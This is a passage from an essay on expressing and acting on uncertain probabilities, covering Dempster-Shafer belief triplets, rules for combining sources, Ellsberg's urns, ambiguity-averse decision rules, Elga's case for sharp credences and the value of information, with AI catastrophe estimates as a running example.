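The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give the same probability, 25 percent, the concerned group's median estimate in the study of disagreement about AI. An expert with the first triplet claims to have all the relevant evidence, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is only 0.25. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, and the Plausibility is 0.997. A reader given only the 25 percent can't tell how much evidence the expert claims to have.

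Two groups can have the same Belief and still give very different probabilities. The sceptics' 0.1 percent could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25 percent from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. But this is just a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

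The analyst's triplet starts as [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the first two entries by the 30 percent chance that the argument is sound, and assigning the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief is 6 percent and Plausibility is 76 percent. But C/(C + N) is still 20 percent, so the doubt about the argument has not changed the probability.

The reason is that the triplet leaves out the fallback probability. If I is the chance that the argument is unsound, then:

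probability = C + I × fallback probability

Using the record's 0.1 percent as the fallback gives the analyst's 6.1 percent. Lohn's formula in effect uses 20 percent as the fallback, which is the same as the doubtful argument's estimate. That is reasonable for a die, where the unseen faces probably resemble the seen ones, but not for an argument that may be worthless.

### Conflicting sources and bets

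The theory also has rules for combining sources. In one of Lohn's examples, Mrs. Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, they can't both be right, so the case in which both are reliable is contradictory. It has a weight of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. In the other cases, only Peacock is reliable (20 percent), only Scarlett is (15 percent) or neither is (5 percent).

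*Dempster's rule* discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 50 percent in Mustard's guilt and 37.5 percent in Plum's. *Yager's rule* treats the contradiction as ignorance and leaves the Belief in Mustard's guilt at 20 percent.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised a well-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99 percent sure that the patient has concussion. Both give a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor excludes, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 100 percent, even though both doctors think it very unlikely.

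Defenders reply that the rule's result follows from its inputs. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, so if both are perfectly reliable, only a tumour is left. The usual remedy is to allow for unreliable doctors before combining their opinions. If each is 90 percent reliable, belief in a tumour falls from 100 percent to about 1 percent, and meningitis and concussion get 47 percent each. The reply is convincing, and the example shows the harm of taking a source's certainty at face value.

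Interpreting an expert's number is a harder problem. Lohn combines the estimates of two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32 percent. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, it is 4.2 percent by Dempster's rule and 3 percent by Yager's.

Bayes's rule also gives 4.2 percent if everyone started at 50 percent, in which case both experts found evidence against the catastrophe. If everyone started at 1 percent, both experts found evidence for it, and Bayes's rule gives 81 percent. Combining experts' figures for a rare event is therefore unsafe without knowing what they believed before they saw their evidence.

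Critics also object that the theory gives no clear rule for betting. Suppose a ticket pays $60 if the half-seen die lands on a star. The ticket is worth $10 according to Belief and $40 according to Plausibility. Philippe Smets proposed reasoning with Belief and Plausibility, then converting them to a probability only when a decision is due, by dividing the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. If the outcomes are star and blank, the star gets half of the ignorance and the ticket is worth $25. If an unseen face could also have a circle, the star gets a third and the ticket is worth $20. The ticket's value therefore depends on how someone lists the outcomes, which is a poor way to choose a fallback probability.

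Lohn accepts that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and says the main aim is to describe risks better, not to measure them more accurately. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, also grants that it provides "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". It is useful to ask an expert to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it separately, but calculating with the answers is much harder to justify.

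### What a stated number includes

In the forum post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo blames many failed conversations about AI risk on unstated conventions. Some people report what their model of the world implies, while others first allow for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate would report a probability of cooperation near zero under the first convention, but perhaps 10 or 30 percent under the second, which Ngo calls "Knightian norms".

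Ngo favours making the allowance because the question itself may be badly framed. A person who was asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could not have imagined computer science, however carefully they compared the sciences they knew. Ngo would ideally report such beliefs as "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", which closely resembles Lohn's triplet. A person can choose Z by considering how long they have thought about the subject and how many successful predictions they have made, but they can't rely on the content of the model.

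Suppose a speaker says there is a 90 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, meaning that their model contains few ways for humanity to survive. A listener who assumes the figure accounts for unknown flaws in the model will answer that nobody can predict the future that well. The two then argue about forecasting in general instead of the speaker's reasons. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky. He advises people to describe their model ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive") or to say that their figure doesn't account for unknown flaws.

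One reader objected that someone can confidently predict disaster without being confident in a model. This reader found it hard to predict when and how AGI would arrive, and was more pessimistic as a result, because it seems difficult to make a system safe without being able to predict basic facts about it. Another reader added that doubt about a model is reassuring only if the probability of disaster is low when the model is wrong, which follows from the formula for flawed arguments.

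The objection is correct, and it is a further reason to report both figures, as was done for the 17.42 percent estimate. The analyst could say that the argument gives 20 percent and that the estimate is 6.1 percent after allowing for possible flaws in the argument. Readers who trust the argument more, or prefer a different fallback estimate, can then redo the calculation.

A third reader suggested naming the conditions under which the model would fail. Ngo answered that the most important cases are those in which the model's concepts turn out to be meaningless, and that nobody can list those in advance. He is right that such a list will be incomplete, but other people can still use it to see what to check.

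### Ellsberg's urns

Many people act as if doubt about a probability were bad in itself. In a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and urn II contains 50 of each. A person wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn II.

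No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring to bet on red in urn II implies that the chance of red in urn I is below 50 percent, and preferring to bet on black in urn II implies the same about black in urn I. The two chances would then add up to less than 100 percent.

Another version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, which implies that they expect more than 30.

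Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes such behaviour as "deliberate and orderly". He reports that many thoughtful people kept to their choices even after he showed them the conflict with the standard theory, including Savage, who wrote the theory's axioms.

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that people can remove the doubt by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name, which makes the chance of winning exactly 50 percent whatever urn I contains. This is a strong argument against paying extra to bet on urn II. It is less useful for a catastrophe, because a government can't toss a coin to decide which outcome would harm its citizens.

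### Rules for unreliable probabilities

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, proposed a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices. They imagine that Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players well and thinks they are equally good. In the second, she has never heard of either player. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better but not which one. She gives each player a 50 percent chance in all three matches, but she might reasonably bet only on the first.

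One rule for acting on a doubtful estimate starts by discarding every probability distribution that isn't reliable enough. The decision maker then finds each option's lowest expected utility under the remaining distributions and chooses the option for which it is highest.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a safeguard certain to prevent it costs 100. A government that maximizes expected utility should buy the safeguard only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10 percent. At the analyst's estimate of 6.1 percent, the expected loss without the safeguard is about 61, so the government shouldn't buy it. Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, if the probabilities of 20 percent and 0.1 percent are both reliable enough to keep, the worst expected loss without the safeguard is 200, so the government should buy it. If the 20 percent is slightly too unreliable to keep, the worst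 expected loss is 1 and the government shouldn't.

The decision thus depends on where someone sets the bar for reliability, since a probability just above the bar counts fully and one just below it is ignored. The rule also doesn't account for differences in credibility among the remaining probabilities. The paper *Knightian uncertainty* describes a similar temptation in regulation to eliminate the worst case whenever officials can't assign probabilities. That can be very expensive, and every option may have a terrible worst case if officials consider unlikely enough possibilities.

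The *smooth ambiguity model*, which the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, has no such cut-off. For each possible probability p, it takes the expected utility EU(p) of an option, applies a function φ (phi) to it, and averages the results using second-order probabilities μ(p):

value of an option = sum over all p of μ(p) × φ(EU(p))

If φ is a straight line, the model gives the same choices as ordinary expected utility. If φ bends so that bad expected outcomes count more than proportionally, the decision maker is averse to doubt about the probability. A simple choice of φ squares each expected loss. The analyst's expected losses are 200 with a weight of 0.3 and 1 with a weight of 0.7. The weighted average of their squares is about 12,000, and the square root of that is about 110. Someone with this φ considers the doubtful risk as bad as a certain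 loss of 110, so they would buy the safeguard. With a power of 1.5 instead of 2, the equivalent loss is about 90 and they wouldn't buy it. As the power grows, the equivalent loss approaches the worst case of 200.

The model separates the analyst's judgment about which probability is more credible from their attitude to doubt more clearly than Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule does. But it needs second-order probabilities, which people who prefer ranges say they don't have. It also gives no reason to choose one curve over another, so a government that buys the safeguard because it used a power of 2 has to explain to its citizens why it didn't use 1.5.

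### The case for a single probability

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because there is no good account of how imprecise ones should guide choices. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow is 10 to 80 percent, and you know that I will offer you two bets in a row:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

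Suppose you are offered two bets on rain. Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it is irrational to reject both. Someone with a precise probability of rain will always accept at least one, because A is attractive if that probability is below 60 percent, and B if it is above 40 percent. If your probability is instead a range from 10 to 80 percent, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. Many proposed rules for deciding with such a range make each bet optional, so they allow you to reject both.

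Stricter rules avoid this but create other problems. Under one rule, you bet as though your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent. You should then value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision that ranges were meant to avoid. Under another rule, your range narrows after each choice, so rejecting bet A makes you more confident of rain. But then wearing a raincoat would also have to make you more confident of rain, although wearing one is not evidence about the weather.

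Elga also rejects rules that require you to accept bet B because you rejected bet A. He argues that the money at stake in bet B is the same whether or not you were offered bet A, so if you care only about money, the earlier offer can't change what it is rational to do.

Elga's 2010 paper said that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule fails his test. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he conceded that it passes if you look ahead. You know that if you accept bet A, you will also accept bet B to secure the $5, and that if you reject bet A, you will reject bet B too and gain nothing. So under the rule, you should accept both.

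According to the errata, the rule can also require you to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a bet wins $15 if a fair coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. Its expected gain is $2.50, so you would take it. A sealed envelope contains a card that says "heads" or "tails", and your probability for "heads" on the card ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

Someone who has seen both now offers to tell you whether the coin matches the card. If they match, the coin landed heads only if the card reads "heads", so your probability that the coin landed heads also ranges from 0 to 100 percent. The worst case is a loss of $10, so under the rule you decline the bet. The same happens if they don't match. Since either answer would lead you to decline a good bet, under the rule you should pay up to $2.50 not to hear it.

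Others have tried to defend imprecise probabilities. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also rejects his conclusion. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz follows Sarah Moss in suggesting that people with imprecise beliefs should accept a precise probability when making a decision. This resembles Smets's approach and seems to be what a careful government would do anyway.

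Elga's argument is persuasive about action, because a government that refuses to use any probability can end up with a set of policies that is worse than an alternative set no matter what happens. But the argument doesn't show that a single number is the best way to *report* a belief. Someone can act on an estimate of 6.1 percent and still tell others that a review could raise it to 20 percent.

### The price of further study

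In a passage that Halldén quotes, Keynes saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. Expected-utility theory provides one, the *value of information*, which is how much a study is expected to improve the decision. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who maximizes expected utility by the usual rules, so such a person has no reason to avoid it.

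Here the difference between a firm estimate and a doubtful one has a monetary value. Suppose two governments face the same catastrophe, which would cause a loss of 1,000, and can buy the same safeguard for 100. One knows the risk is 6.1 percent, as it might know the odds in a lottery. The other has the analyst's estimate. Each can first commission a study that would show for certain whether the analyst's argument is sound.

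| | Firm 6.1% | Doubtful 6.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | 61 | 61 |
| Choice without a study | No safeguard | No safeguard |
| Risk after the study | 6.1% | 20% (30% chance) or 0.1% (70% chance) |
| Choice after the study | No safeguard | Safeguard only if the risk is 20% |
| Most the study is worth | 0 | 30 |

If the study finds that the risk is 20 percent, the government with the doubtful estimate pays 100 for the safeguard and avoids an expected loss of 200, a net saving of 100. The chance of that finding is 30 percent, so the study is worth up to 30 to this government. The government with the firm estimate should pay nothing for the study, because no result would change its decision.

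A study is valuable only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a third government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 9.5 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 1 percent. Its average is also 6.1 percent, but the safeguard isn't worth 100 at either figure, so learning the true one would be worth nothing. To work out what a study is worth, the government needs to know which estimates could result and how likely each one is. Of the five forms of report, only a probability with its resilience can provide this information, and only if the analyst also gives the 30 percent chance that the argument is sound.

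Real studies can be wrong. If the study is right about the argument 80 percent of the time, it is worth about 10 instead of 30. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a finding that the argument is sound would leave the expected loss at 79, below the cost of the safeguard. To justify buying the safeguard, the study would need to produce evidence at least 2.3 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it isn't. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, 20 years of evidence provided a factor of only 1.22.

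Delay also reduces the value of a study, since its result is useful only if the government can still buy the safeguard. If the catastrophe could happen before the study ends, buying the safeguard for 100 at once may be better than waiting, even if it later turns out to be unnecessary.
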